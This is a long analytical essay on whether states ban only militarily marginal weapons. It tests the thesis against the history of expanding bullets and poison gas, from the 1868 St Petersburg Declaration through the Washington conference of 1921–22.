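# The claim that states ban only militarily marginal weapons

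## The claim and what counts as a weapon of little value

States have made treaties against particular weapons since 1868, when a conference at St Petersburg renounced small exploding bullets. Later agreements covered expanding bullets, poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. Over the same period governments refused to give up submarines, bombers or high explosives, and nine countries still keep nuclear weapons. A long-standing explanation, which can be called the marginality thesis, is that states accept and keep a ban on a weapon only if it offers them little military value. If this is right, campaigners against cruel weapons mostly win bans on weapons that soldiers have already lost interest in, and no treaty will stop states from adopting a new weapon that works well.

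The thesis is that states ban a weapon only if it has little military value. A weapon that armies wanted but their governments gave up anyway would be evidence against it. A useless weapon that remains legal would not, because the thesis does not imply that states ban every useless weapon.

The legal scholar M. W. Royse gave the claim its classic statement in *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), after reviewing the proceedings of the international conferences on the rules of war, chiefly the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. In 1899 the great powers rejected Russian proposals to freeze or restrict armies, military budgets, rifles, naval guns and explosives. They agreed to ban expanding bullets, shells that spread asphyxiating gas and, for five years, the dropping of projectiles from balloons, which at the time drifted with the wind. An American delegate, Captain Crozier, told his colleagues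 that they had left other weapons alone in order to preserve their "efficacy", although this might mean more suffering. Royse concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

Royse argued that law can limit what people do in their own interest within a country because a government stands above them all, but no such authority stands above states at war. A conference can therefore write down rules that disadvantage nobody, such as those for the care of the wounded, but it fails as soon as one participant regards the weapon in question as vital. He concluded that rules of war restrain a weapon in three circumstances: when it has become obsolete, when the rule puts no state at a disadvantage, or when the weapon is not vital to anyone's forces. He gave morality a small role through what he called social sanction, the minimum standards of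 a civilisation. In his view, social sanction had ended the enslavement of captives and might restrain the use of an indiscriminate weapon for a time, but it was a weak check because wartime propaganda could easily stretch those standards.

Political scientists associate the claim with realism, the school of international relations that explains state behavior in terms of power and security and gives law and morality little independent influence. Realists treat each state as a single calculating actor with no government above it to enforce promises. In their view, a state that gives up an effective weapon therefore takes a risk, and nobody will compensate it for doing so.

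Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy, who wrote the introduction to Royse's book, concluded from Royse's sentence that a nation neglects any possible weapon at its peril. Scholars of weapons law still quote the sentence, and some add that a weapon's usefulness can change and differs between armies. The best-known critics are the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald. Their *Norms and Deterrence* (1996) refers to a "realist dictum that only useless weapons are banned" and argues that both chemical and nuclear weapons are counterexamples. The view they criticize holds that norms prohibit only what states did not want to do anyway. The historian Bret Devereaux takes a similar view in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), which discusses why modern armies have so little use for gas and concludes that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically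 useless anyway".

### Three strengths of the claim

People who defend the thesis do not all defend the same thing, and an example that ruins one version may leave another untouched.

The absolute version of the claim is that states never ban useful weapons, and one clear counterexample would refute it. Royse comes close to this version in his foreword, where he says that at no time in modern history had an effective weapon "been voluntarily curbed to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". The words "to the disadvantage" make his claim harder to refute, because a state that gives up an effective weapon but benefits overall, since its rivals have had to give it up too, is not a counterexample.

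A probabilistic version of the claim is that usefulness lowers the odds of a ban. Royse's formula, with its "more or less", fits this version, but his foreword does not. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which draws lessons for artificial intelligence from arms control, also fits. It says agreements are likelier to succeed when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. It lists three other conditions: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, some way to check compliance, and a small number of states whose consent is necessary. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise claims only that the limited value of chemical and biological weapons made restraint easier. On this version, a fairly useful weapon can end up banned if people find it horrible enough. No single case can refute the claim, so it is safer to hold but less informative. Testing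 it properly would require comparing many weapons, including those nobody ever tried to ban, and there are few treaties to study.

Devereaux's position is best read as a version of the claim in which only a weapon's value to the great powers matters. He writes that bans come once a weapon has stopped being useful to the great powers, which may then enforce the ban on smaller states. On this reading, a weapon that mainly helps weak armies should be easy to ban, and the claim would be wrong if a great power gave up a weapon its own forces wanted. The claim also assumes that the great powers want the same things, and Royse's evidence on submarines makes that doubtful. Britain, then the strongest naval power, was ready to ban the submarine in 1899 if everyone else agreed, and proposed abolishing it at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. France and the United States opposed a ban both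 times, and the submarine stayed legal.

### Four measures of value

Everything now depends on what "useful" means, and writers on the subject move between at least four meanings, often without saying so.

The simplest measure is battlefield effect, which is how much damage the weapon does or how well it performs its task. Value over replacement is what the weapon adds beyond the best permitted weapon that could do the same job, so even a deadly weapon can add little. Devereaux uses this second measure when he compares gas shells with an equivalent amount of high explosive and finds the gas less effective. An article published by the American Legion (2013) calls uselessness too easy an explanation for the ban on chemical weapons, but it also notes that a country like the United States has other means of accomplishing its missions.

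A weapon's net value is its value to the user after subtracting the effects of enemy defences, retaliation, and harm to the user's own forces and alliances. Poisoned wells are an old example of a weapon with such drawbacks, and Royse explains their disappearance partly by the danger to the army that poisoned them.

Relative advantage is how much a weapon helps one state compared with its rivals when all of them may have it. Fisher's introduction to *Aerial Bombardment* gives an example. In 1804 the British prime minister, William Pitt, hired the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop underwater attack, and the next year Fulton blew up a brig in front of him. Earl St Vincent thought Pitt a fool to encourage "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want". Britain stood to lose more from an effective submarine than from a poor one. Delegates at The Hague reasoned the same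 way in 1899, when the Dutch representative argued that the conference could not forbid the submarine torpedo boat because it was a weapon for the weak.

An invented example shows how much the measures of a weapon's value can differ. Suppose two hostile neighbours could each have the burrower, a small crawling charge that enters bunkers through drains and air shafts. One state is rich, with an air force, many command bunkers of its own, and allies who lend it airfields. The other is poor and isolated, with some old artillery and few bunkers. In trials the burrower destroys eight bunkers out of ten. The rich state's guided bombs already destroy seven at the same cost, while the poor state's guns destroy two.

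Either side can fit steel gratings, which reduce the burrower's score from eight to six. If the rich state uses the burrower, the enemy will use it against the rich state's command bunkers, and an ally disgusted by the weapon will close its airfields to the rich state. The poor state risks less because it has few bunkers and no ally to offend.

| Measure | Rich state | Poor neighbour |
|---|---|---|
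| Battlefield effect | 8 bunkers in 10 | 8 bunkers in 10 |
| Value over replacement | 1 more than its bombs | 6 more than its guns |
| Net value | Probably below zero | Well above zero |
| Relative advantage if both have it | Loses ground | Gains ground |

Suppose the rich state proposes a ban and would honour it. If we measure the weapon's value by battlefield effect, the proposal is a striking counterexample to the thesis, because the state is offering to give up a weapon that destroys four-fifths of its targets. On the other three measures, the thesis predicts the offer. The poor neighbour's refusal fits the thesis on every measure. A defender of the thesis can therefore almost always save it by choosing the measure after seeing the result, while a critic can almost always refute it by considering only battlefield effect.

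Net value is an especially suspect measure because it can include the effects of moral revulsion. The ally in the example closed its airfields because its people found the weapon disgusting. If the loss of those airfields is counted against the weapon's military value, a restraint that morality produced appears to support the thesis. Devereaux includes lost diplomatic capital and soldiers' reluctance to deliver inhumane weapons among the reasons not to bother with gas, though he insists that battlefield performance is the main one. A fair assessment would separate the disadvantages of any equally powerful weapon, such as retaliation, from those that arise only because people already think this one is wrong.

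### What states give up

Treaties also differ in how much they require states to give up. A ban on use forbids using a weapon in war but lets states keep it. The balloon declaration of 1899 was a ban on use, so armies could still experiment with aircraft while it was in force. A ban on possession forbids having the weapon at all. A limit lets states keep an agreed number or type, as when the Washington conference fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5-5-3.

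Bans on possession are a harder test of the thesis than bans on use or limits. A state that accepts a ban on use can keep its stocks as insurance and answer a violation in kind, so it gives up little as long as others keep their promises. Early bans on use demanded even less. The Hague declaration on asphyxiating shells bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and, as Price and Tannenwald point out, it lapsed the moment a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. A ban on possession removes the insurance and exposes a compliant state to the detection lag, the time between a rival's breach and its discovery. If states accept such a ban on a weapon they value, that is much stronger evidence against the thesis than a promise not to use it first. States may negotiate limits precisely because a weapon is useful, each hoping to cap what the others have, so a limit on an effective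 weapon refutes only the view that such weapons escape all regulation.

### Unnecessary suffering

Some of the apparent support for the claim comes from how lawyers wrote the rules. One of the oldest principles in the law of weapons forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries beyond what their military purpose requires. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 stated that the legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Under the Declaration, arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond that aim.

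Because of the word "uselessly," a weapon that causes terrible wounds can be legal if it wins battles but is illegal if it does not. Royse cites the English jurist W. E. Hall for the view that the amount of suffering is immaterial if the result is proportionate to it. States that apply such a rule will tend to prohibit weapons of low military value, even if every delegate is a humanitarian with no interest in power. The link between low value and prohibition is therefore partly a product of the legal definition, and it cannot by itself show that states care only about power.

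The principle has also stayed vague, which leaves the weighing largely to the armed forces. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces a century of disagreement over its wording. A draft declaration of 1874 prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which points to the designer's intention. The English text of the 1899 Hague rules used "of a nature to cause", which points to the weapon's effects. The 1907 English text went back to "calculated", though the official French text never changed. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting the victims of war, returned to "of a nature".

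In 1997 the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to settle the matter with medical data. Its project on superfluous injury proposed four criteria, any one of which would condemn a weapon:

- a specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement as a foreseeable effect;
- deaths above 25 per cent in the field or 5 per cent in hospital;
- wounds of the gravest class on the Red Cross scale;
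- effects for which medicine has no well-recognised and proven treatment.

This list does not include military purpose. If states had adopted it, a highly effective weapon could have failed the test because of its wounds alone, and the law would no longer have tended to support the marginality thesis. But governments objected to a test based only on effects. They also questioned the data, which came from Red Cross hospitals and so mostly described wounded civilians who had not received the first aid that armies give their own soldiers. The Committee abandoned the project by 2001. The episode gives the thesis only limited support, because the complaint about the data was fair.

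The bias affects only part of weapons law. A separate principle, discrimination, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Under the 1977 protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Military usefulness does not excuse a weapon under that rule. Uncontrollable weapons are often poor weapons, but this is a fact about warfare rather than part of the definition. A ban based on danger to civilians is therefore a somewhat cleaner test of the thesis than one based on the cruelty of wounds.

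### The three-part test and the danger of circularity

A case counts against the claim if armed forces considered the weapon useful at the time, states banned it anyway, and they obeyed the ban even when using the weapon would have benefited them.

The best evidence on the first point is what officers wrote before the ban, such as trial reports, war plans and orders for more of the weapon. Hindsight is a poor substitute because delegates could act only on what they believed when they signed. They might give up a weapon that later proved valuable or keep one that disappointed. The measure of value should also be the same in every case. Value over replacement and net value are the fairest to the thesis, since no sensible staff officer would pay for a weapon that adds nothing or does its owner more harm than good.

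Obedience to a ban is harder to establish. A state that was never tempted to use the weapon proves little by abstaining, and a state that held back for fear of retaliation in kind was following its interests, as a realist would expect. The best evidence comes from wars in which the weapon would have helped and the enemy could not retaliate. Price and Tannenwald believe that several such cases exist, among them the American campaign against Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where the United States did not use gas. If one such case survives scrutiny, it refutes the absolute version of the claim, and also the great-power version if the state that held back was a great power. It would take more than one case to cast doubt on the probabilistic version.

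This reasoning fails if the evidence of uselessness comes from the ban itself. Price and Tannenwald call the mistake a "backward teleology". People assume that a weapon nobody used cannot have been much use, and then give its uselessness as the reason nobody used it. The error is easy to make because a prohibition can make a weapon less useful. An army that expects never to use a weapon does not train with it, improve it or keep enough of it in store, and after twenty years its officers can truthfully say that it would be of little help. The cause may be a weapons taboo, a shared belief that using a certain weapon is unacceptable however useful it is. *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that gas never lived up to the catastrophic predictions of the 1920s, to some extent because of the taboo's own effects.

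Critics of the thesis may be tempted, in turn, to credit a taboo whenever a weapon goes unused. Price and Tannenwald admit that almost any outcome can be given a rational explanation in retrospect, and the same is true of explanations based on norms. They also concede that they did not study weapons that never acquired a taboo, a comparison that might have shown what sets the forbidden ones apart.

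Royse himself was not careful enough about this. He lists the expanding bullet among the obsolete means of warfare and elsewhere calls it inefficient, as if that explained why the Hague conference banned it. Yet he records in a footnote that the British delegate in 1899 defended the bullet's use in colonial war, arguing that ordinary small-calibre bullets did not stop a charging man. This suggests that the delegate did not consider the expanding bullet obsolete.

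## Expanding bullets

The dispute over expanding bullets followed an earlier agreement about exploding ones. In 1863 Russian engineers developed a rifle bullet with a small explosive charge to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. Other European states soon had their own. Major George Fosbery, who designed a British version, used it to judge distances in mountain country and thought it also had a "strong moral effect" on the enemy. In 1867 the Russians modified their bullet to explode on hitting soft tissue as well as wood or metal, and the following year Tsar Alexander II proposed a ban.

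The traditional account is that the Tsar wanted to spare soldiers. Sceptics suspect that Russia feared an arms race it could not afford, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Watts cites an imperial letter complaining about the cost of armaments, but it dates from 1898, thirty years after the St Petersburg conference and under a different tsar. Britain's motives are clearer. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, reports that historians trace Britain's reluctance to its army, which was the smallest of any great power and relied on better technology to compensate. Britain and France opposed Prussia's proposal for a broad rule on new weapons, and the conference settled for a ban on one kind of projectile and a general principle in the preamble.

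Russia argued for a partial ban because it wanted to keep using explosive bullets against wagons. The delegates agreed to a stricter one, renouncing every explosive or incendiary projectile under 400 grams, an arbitrary weight that separated rifle bullets from artillery shells. They therefore gave up a weapon that soldiers had a use for. The sacrifice was small, because artillery could still hit the wagons, an ordinary bullet could still disable a man, and the ban applied only in wars between the parties.

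In the twentieth century small explosive projectiles became much more valuable, because armies had to shoot at aircraft and light armoured vehicles. Draft rules for air warfare, drawn up in 1922–23, permitted explosive projectiles "by or against aircraft", even for states that had signed in 1868. Armies later adopted explosive rounds for heavy machine guns and small cannon, with hardly any protest. The British military manual now allows such rounds for destroying equipment even if they also wound people nearby. On the most common reading, all that survives is a ban on bullets designed to explode inside a human body, the use armies needed least. This history is strong evidence for the marginality thesis, because the treaty's text never changed, yet states stopped observing the part that restricted a weapon that had become valuable.

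### Why Britain wanted a bullet that expands

Only the kinetic energy a bullet loses inside the body does damage there. Longuet (2017), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, gives figures for the British .303 rifle cartridge, whose bullet left the barrel with about 3,100 joules. The original bullet, which had a lead core inside a hard metal jacket, kept its shape, went straight through the body and lost about 20 per cent of its energy there, or some 600 joules at close range. When workers cut away the tip of the jacket, the exposed lead flattened into a mushroom shape on impact, and the bullet lost about 80 per cent, or 2,500 joules. As such a bullet slows, it pushes the surrounding tissue outwards and opens a large cavity for a few milliseconds, which destroys flesh well beyond the bullet's path.

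Soldiers had been firing expanding bullets for decades, since plain lead flattens when it hits. In 1874 Sweden proposed extending the 1868 rule to lead bullets, but the proposal failed because changing to a harder metal would have cost too much. Smokeless powder later put so much force on bullets that they needed a jacket to hold together. By the 1890s the European powers were changing to jacketed bullets for technical rather than humanitarian reasons, so a ban on expanding bullets would no longer require most of them to buy anything.

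Britain was the exception because its soldiers complained about the new bullet. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) quotes a 1915 article by Edward Crossman, who recalled that Afghan hill fighters kept coming after a .303 had gone through them and killed several British soldiers who had expected them to drop. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began to modify the bullet, and British troops used expanding bullets on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan. Factories in Britain then made hollow-pointed versions. George Wyndham of the War Office told the House of Commons in July 1899 that one of these, the Mark IV, had been the army's service bullet since February 1898 (Hansard).

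Royse was wrong to list this bullet among the obsolete means of war, because an army does not make a bullet standard issue if it thinks the bullet is useless. It is harder to say how much better it stopped a man. Wyndham refused to publish the army's experiments, saying they were confidential, and the surviving complaints are anecdotes from badly frightened soldiers, though the energy figures make them believable.

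### The debate of 1899

Expanding bullets were not on Tsar Nicholas II's programme for the Hague conference. In *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth (2022) attribute the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds that British bullets inflicted in colonial campaigns. Some medical evidence also supported a ban, but it was poor. Paul von Bruns, a surgeon at Tübingen, had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the horrible results, and his colleague Friedrich von Esmarch then appealed to the delegates for a ban. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston pointed out that Bruns had used German-made soft-nosed Mauser bullets, which differed considerably from the British Dum-Dum. Esmarch thought expanding bullets were perhaps excusable against "fanatical barbarians" and wanted to keep them out of European wars.

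The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the matter. General den Beer Poortugael said that his government had instructed him to demand a formal ban on the Dum-Dum and similar projectiles because they made incurable wounds. He added that ordinary small-calibre bullets were enough to stop an attack. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia said that the Dum-Dum had proved cruel in the two wars in which it had been used.

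Sir John Ardagh, for Britain, replied that the Tübingen bullets differed in construction and effect. He said the English public would never tolerate a projectile that caused useless suffering. But he argued that fully jacketed bullets did not sufficiently protect British soldiers against determined enemies, and he spoke of the need to stop "savage races". This dismayed the other delegates. Arthur Raffalovich of Russia told him that such a distinction between enemies was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Ardagh voted against the rule, though he said he wholly approved of its principles.

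The American delegate, Captain Crozier, objected on different grounds. He complained that nobody had tried to prove that the Dum-Dum was needlessly cruel. He also thought it a mistake to ban a type of construction, because someone might invent a bullet that expanded evenly and wounded no more severely than necessary, and a state denied expanding bullets might turn to something crueller. He wanted instead to ban any bullet that wounded more severely than was necessary to put a man out of action at once. The majority kept the narrower text, under which the parties abstain from using "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body".

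On 21 July 1899 the conference adopted the declaration by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining. The vote went almost exactly as the thesis predicts. Britain, the one great power known to value the bullet, refused the ban, while most of the states that voted for it gave up nothing their armies were using. William Conant Church, who edited the American *Army and Navy Journal*, called the majority hypocrites in an editorial that September, which Armed Forces Journal reprinted in *Today in AFJ History* (2013). He also repeated an English writer's claim that Russia's newest rifle bullet was crueller than the Dum-Dum.

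However, Ardagh's argument does not fit the text he was voting on. The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* bound its parties only in wars with one another, and it stopped binding them if a state outside the agreement joined either side. The Afghan hill fighters and the Sudanese were not parties, so Britain could have signed and kept using the bullet in the wars Ardagh described.

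One reason for refusing was practical. Two British writers, J. B. Hamilton and Arthur Barker, had argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 1898 that it would be absurd to give troops a different weapon for colonial enemies. The other possible reason is that the War Office also wanted the bullet for European wars, which would explain why it had become standard issue for the whole army. Defenders of the thesis often say that the bullet was valuable only in colonial wars. Britain did argue colonial need in public, but the army's choice of ammunition suggests a wider need.

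### Britain gives it up

In July 1899, Wyndham said that the Mark IV had gone to the troops in South Africa. War with the Boer republics there began in October. On 26 October, according to Hansard, he told the Commons that British soldiers in South Africa had used no hollow-pointed bullets, and he offered to show a sceptical Irish member, John Dillon, a fully covered Mark II. If both answers were accurate, the army had changed its ammunition within four months. The *Daily Mail* praised the government for going back to the older bullet.

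No treaty obliged Britain to do this, because it had not signed. The change may also have made British bullets less effective. In November an English local newspaper reported that Boers often did not notice until long afterwards that one had hit them. The best evidence against the thesis in this episode is that a great power seems to have put aside a bullet it had chosen for its entire army just as a serious war began.

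Wyndham gave no reason for the change, however, so supply or mechanical trouble may have played a part. The Boers also had modern rifles and could have used expanding bullets in return. Yet the bullet's reputation had plainly become a burden. Chas notes that almost no British newspaper defended it during the war, although the press had argued for it before. A defender of the thesis could argue that bad publicity reduced the bullet's net value, but the publicity was bad because people thought the bullet was wrong.

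Britain joined the declaration on 30 August 1907, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations signed at The Hague* (1907) records. Watts thinks Britain probably joined because the declaration applied only to wars between parties, and Britain's objections had mainly concerned colonial fighting. But the text Britain rejected in 1899 had the same limit, so something else must have changed. By 1907 the army had dropped its plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Britain's military delegates recommended signing only if the ban was universal, because they feared meeting an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" when Britain had none.

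That fear shows that British officers still thought the bullet worked. Their government accepted the ban anyway, which counts against the absolute version of the thesis. The case is still consistent with Royse's wording, which has a proviso about disadvantage, because the British delegates were trying to make sure that their rivals gave up the bullet too.

### Obedience and the lawful alternatives

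During the First World War, each side accused the other of using dum-dums. Cornish, in *Expanding Bullets*, describes a German allegation that Britain had designed its standard rifle bullet so that soldiers could break off the nose. Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, argues that "dum-dum" had become a label for an enemy or a criminal, and reproduces a German propaganda postcard from about 1916 that used the label against the French. Meanwhile, hunters and police forces routinely adopted expanding ammunition.

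Coupland and Loye write in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (2003) that they knew of many accusations that the treaty was violated in its first century, but of none that had been proved. Lena Trabucco is more critical in a Hoover Institution essay, saying that loopholes and weak enforcement undermined compliance. The two judgments are partly about different things, because using the bullet against people outside the treaty did not break it, even if it looks bad as a record of humanitarian restraint.

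The clean record would count for more if armies had badly missed the expanding bullet, but it is doubtful that they missed it for rifles. A pointed, fully jacketed bullet can travel some way through the body nose first and then turn side-on. It then presents a much larger surface to the tissue, slows sharply and gives up its energy much as an expanding bullet does. Some also break apart as they turn. W. F. Stevenson, writing in the *British Medical Journal* in 1914, already found it ironic that people called Germany's new pointed bullet humane, since it tumbled at the slightest resistance. Longuet accepts that some lawful bullets make wounds similar to those of the Dum-Dum. The expanding bullet's advantage over lawful bullets therefore fell a good deal after 1899, even though its own battlefield effect had not changed.

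Expanding bullets retained some military value. Some American soldiers complained that their standard M855 rifle round was ineffective at the short ranges of urban fighting, a complaint similar to one British troops had made about the .303. In 2010, the American military lawyer Joshua Berry argued for reconsidering the ban, citing the example of a suicide bomber whom soldiers must stop at once.

Switzerland later tried to bring the rule closer to its purpose by proposing a protocol to the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. The protocol would have prohibited any bullet that, when fired from 25 metres or more, transferred more than 20 joules per centimetre to the body over the first 15 centimetres. That limit allows about 300 joules over the full 15 centimetres, roughly an eighth of what the Dum-Dum delivered. It would have applied to tumbling bullets as well as expanding ones, and so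 to ammunition that armies relied on. Watts reports that at meetings between 1997 and 2001, governments rejected both an international centre for testing bullet wounds and a place on the agenda for a rule on small-calibre bullets. They had kept the ban on expanding bullets for a century but would not extend it to bullets that cause severe wounds in other ways.

### Police ammunition and the law up to 2026

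Police forces in New York, France and several Swiss cantons use expanding bullets. Officers usually fire pistols at short range, often near bystanders, to stop one person quickly. A bullet that expands is more likely to stay in the body it hits and less likely to ricochet. Police would be unlikely to choose such ammunition if expansion had no practical value, so their choice counts against the suggestion that the 1899 conference banned an ineffective weapon.

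The comparison with rifles is loose, though. A common 9 mm police bullet leaves the barrel with about 490 joules. Even if all of that energy goes into the body, it is less than the jacketed .303 bullet delivered, which British soldiers thought too weak. Coupland and Loye, whom Longuet quotes, put the death rate from abdominal wounds at about 12 per cent for a 500-joule wound when surgery is available. For a 3,000-joule wound it is above 50 per cent and perhaps near 90. Expansion helps a pistol because the pistol has so little energy to waste, so its benefit there reveals little about what an infantry rifle would gain.

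The wartime prohibition has widened on paper. The declaration has 59 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899*, and the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that customary law binds all other states too, in both civil wars and wars between states. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made using expanding bullets in an international conflict a war crime, in words copied from the declaration. In 2010 the court's member states extended the crime to civil wars, but they also narrowed it by requiring that the accused knew the bullet would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect. Specialists in weapons law see room for exceptions for hostage rescues, where a bullet that passes through its target may kill the hostage, and for sniper rounds whose tips are left open for accuracy.

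British, Canadian and Australian military manuals condemn expanding bullets. The United States never joined the declaration. It had earlier indicated that it would apply the terms in international conflicts, but a 2013 Defense Department review concluded that customary law contains no separate ban. The department's *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015 and updated in 2023, forbids an expanding bullet only if it is designed to cause superfluous injury. The manual quotes Crozier's objections from 1899 and cites widespread police use as evidence that governments do not consider such bullets inherently inhumane.

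This reading was immediately useful to the US Army, which in 2015 was looking to order at least 280,000 new pistols and said they should be compatible with jacketed hollow-point ammunition. According to The Strategist's *Rethinking hollow point ammunition*, such ammunition lets a 9 mm pistol match the effect of heavier calibres. Longuet agrees that a low-energy expanding bullet need not cause superfluous injury, but he objects to using this to deny that the customary ban exists. He also observed in 2017 that the United States had so far made the argument only for handguns. A pistol bullet is too short and slow to tumble as a rifle bullet does, so for pistols, unlike rifles, an army has no lawful bullet of the same calibre with the same effect as an expanding one.

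## Poison gas in the two world wars

In 1899, the Hague Peace Conference banned expanding bullets and gas shells. Its *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* committed its parties to give up projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This was easy to accept because no army yet had gas shells. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, attributes the ban largely to the delegates' wish to agree on something.

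Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the declaration. He argued that until someone had built a gas shell, nobody could know whether it would be decisive or whether it would be crueller than other weapons. He also saw no logic in forbidding armies to choke men with gas when navies could torpedo a ship at midnight and drown hundreds. Watts quotes his remark that people had always called new weapons barbarous but armies had adopted them in the end. The United States never joined the declaration, and Britain stayed out until 1907.

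This ban fits the marginality thesis only loosely, because the delegates gave up a weapon whose value they could not estimate. Most of them seem to have treated that unknown value as a low one. Mahan thought the uncertainty was a reason to keep the option open, which is how a realist would expect a great power to reason.

### Gas on the Western Front

By the end of 1914, machine guns and quick-firing artillery had driven both sides in France and Belgium into trenches. General Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the German General Staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches. Mattox (2020) recounts in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that Falkenhayn saw gas as a superior weapon that would not overtax German industry. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let about 150 tons of chlorine drift over the French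 lines. The defenders choked or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. The Germans advanced a short way and dug in. Few of Falkenhayn's officers had expected the attack to succeed, and he had supplied no reserves to exploit it.

Germany argued that the attack was legal because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles. Once the other side had retaliated, each government said that its enemy's breach had released it from the rule. The declaration still had some effect on the Allies. Price (1995) reports in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* that Britain and France at first forbade shells filled with phosgene, a much deadlier gas than chlorine. The French permitted them only at the end of February 1916, when the situation at Verdun looked critical. The director of the French chemical service said in 1919 that France had held the shells back until Germany fired something comparably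 toxic. Price advises caution about such post-war accounts. Even if this one is true, the law delayed the shells by some months, and France dropped the restriction when it was in danger.

Gas did not break the stalemate, partly because defences improved quickly. Within days of the Ypres attack soldiers were breathing through wet cloth, and by 1916 the main armies on the Western Front had effective masks. Wind was another problem. At Loos in September 1915, British chlorine lingered or blew back in places and gassed more than 2,000 British soldiers. Chemists then found new agents, but each one gave an army only a short advantage before the enemy adapted.

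Mustard gas, which Germany first fired in July 1917, was harder to defend against because it burned the skin and stayed on the ground for days. But it also kept any troops from advancing over that ground, so it suited defenders, or attackers sealing off a flank. No gas solved the attacker's main problem, which was moving guns and reserves across broken country before the defender could bring up fresh troops by rail.

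Gas was still useful for lesser tasks. Gunners fired more slowly in masks, and in 1918 German bombardments mixed gas with high explosive to silence Allied batteries. By then, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, high commands had left the use of gas shells to battlefield commanders, and frontline soldiers regarded gas as one nuisance among many. When the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides suspected the Committee's motives.

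By the usual estimate, armies released about 125,000 tons of chemical agents during the First World War. Mattox estimates roughly 1.29 million gas casualties. About 93 per cent survived, and about 12 per cent were permanently disabled. The survival rate implies about 90,000 deaths, or one for every 1.4 tons of gas, in a war that killed some nine million soldiers. The death rate varied greatly between armies. Official British figures list 180,983 men gassed and 6,062 killed, a rate of 3.3 per cent. By the usual estimates, Russian troops, who had poor masks, suffered more than half of all gas deaths.

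### What the experts believed in the 1920s

Despite these results, many concluded that gas was worth the trouble. Fritz Haber, the chemist who had led Germany's gas programme, said on receiving his Nobel Prize that no army could ignore poison gas in a future war. The British military writers B. H. Liddell Hart and J. F. C. Fuller expected armies to use it in attack and defence, and from tanks, ships and aircraft. Winston Churchill, then Britain's war minister, complained in 1919 of "squeamishness about the use of gas" and recommended using it against what he called uncivilised tribes.

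Supporters also called gas humane, mainly because of its low death rate. An American article of 1935 compared the death rate among American gas casualties, two per cent, with the 24 per cent among men wounded by bullets or shrapnel. In his official study of casualties in 1928, Colonel Harry Gilchrist of the US Army argued that the low death rate was a military advantage, because a wounded man needs four or five people to look after him and so burdens an army more than a dead one. The American Legion, the veterans' organisation, declared in 1926 that gas was among the most humane weapons and also the most effective at ending a war.

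The official statistics understated the harm gas did. The Trench notes that they left out whole categories of victims, as declassified documents later revealed, and that nobody had yet studied the long-term effects. Opponents of gas cared more about how each victim suffered and about the danger to civilians than about the totals. Still, these claims show that the military profession of the 1920s was divided over whether gas was useful. The officers who knew most about gas were the most enthusiastic, though they also had an interest in protecting their departments.

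After the First World War, the American and British gas services were fighting to survive and the chemical industry wanted tariffs, so both publicised terrifying stories about future gas attacks. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, drawing on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline about a poison that killed with three drops. Price and Tannenwald argue that this campaign backfired by creating the public demand for a ban. By 1926 members of the same service were playing down the danger, and the president of the American Chemical Society blamed public feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

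### The bans of 1922 and 1925

The victors had already forbidden Germany to make or import gas under Article 171 of the Versailles Treaty. The five main naval powers considered a general rule on gas at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, and a subcommittee of experts advised against any special ban. The subcommittee reported on 6 January 1922 that governments could not stop research on new gases or restrict the manufacture of chemicals that industry used in peacetime. It thought the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians, as states might do for high explosives. This limit would still let armies use gas against each other. General Amos Fries, of the US Chemical Warfare Service, gave the American government the same advice.

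The American delegation overruled its own experts. The General Board of the US Navy had recommended an unreserved ban because gas "threatens to become so efficient as to endanger the very existence of civilization". The admirals wanted a ban because they expected gas to work too well, which is almost the reverse of the marginality thesis. A sceptic might object that they were offering to give up a weapon that mattered more to the army.

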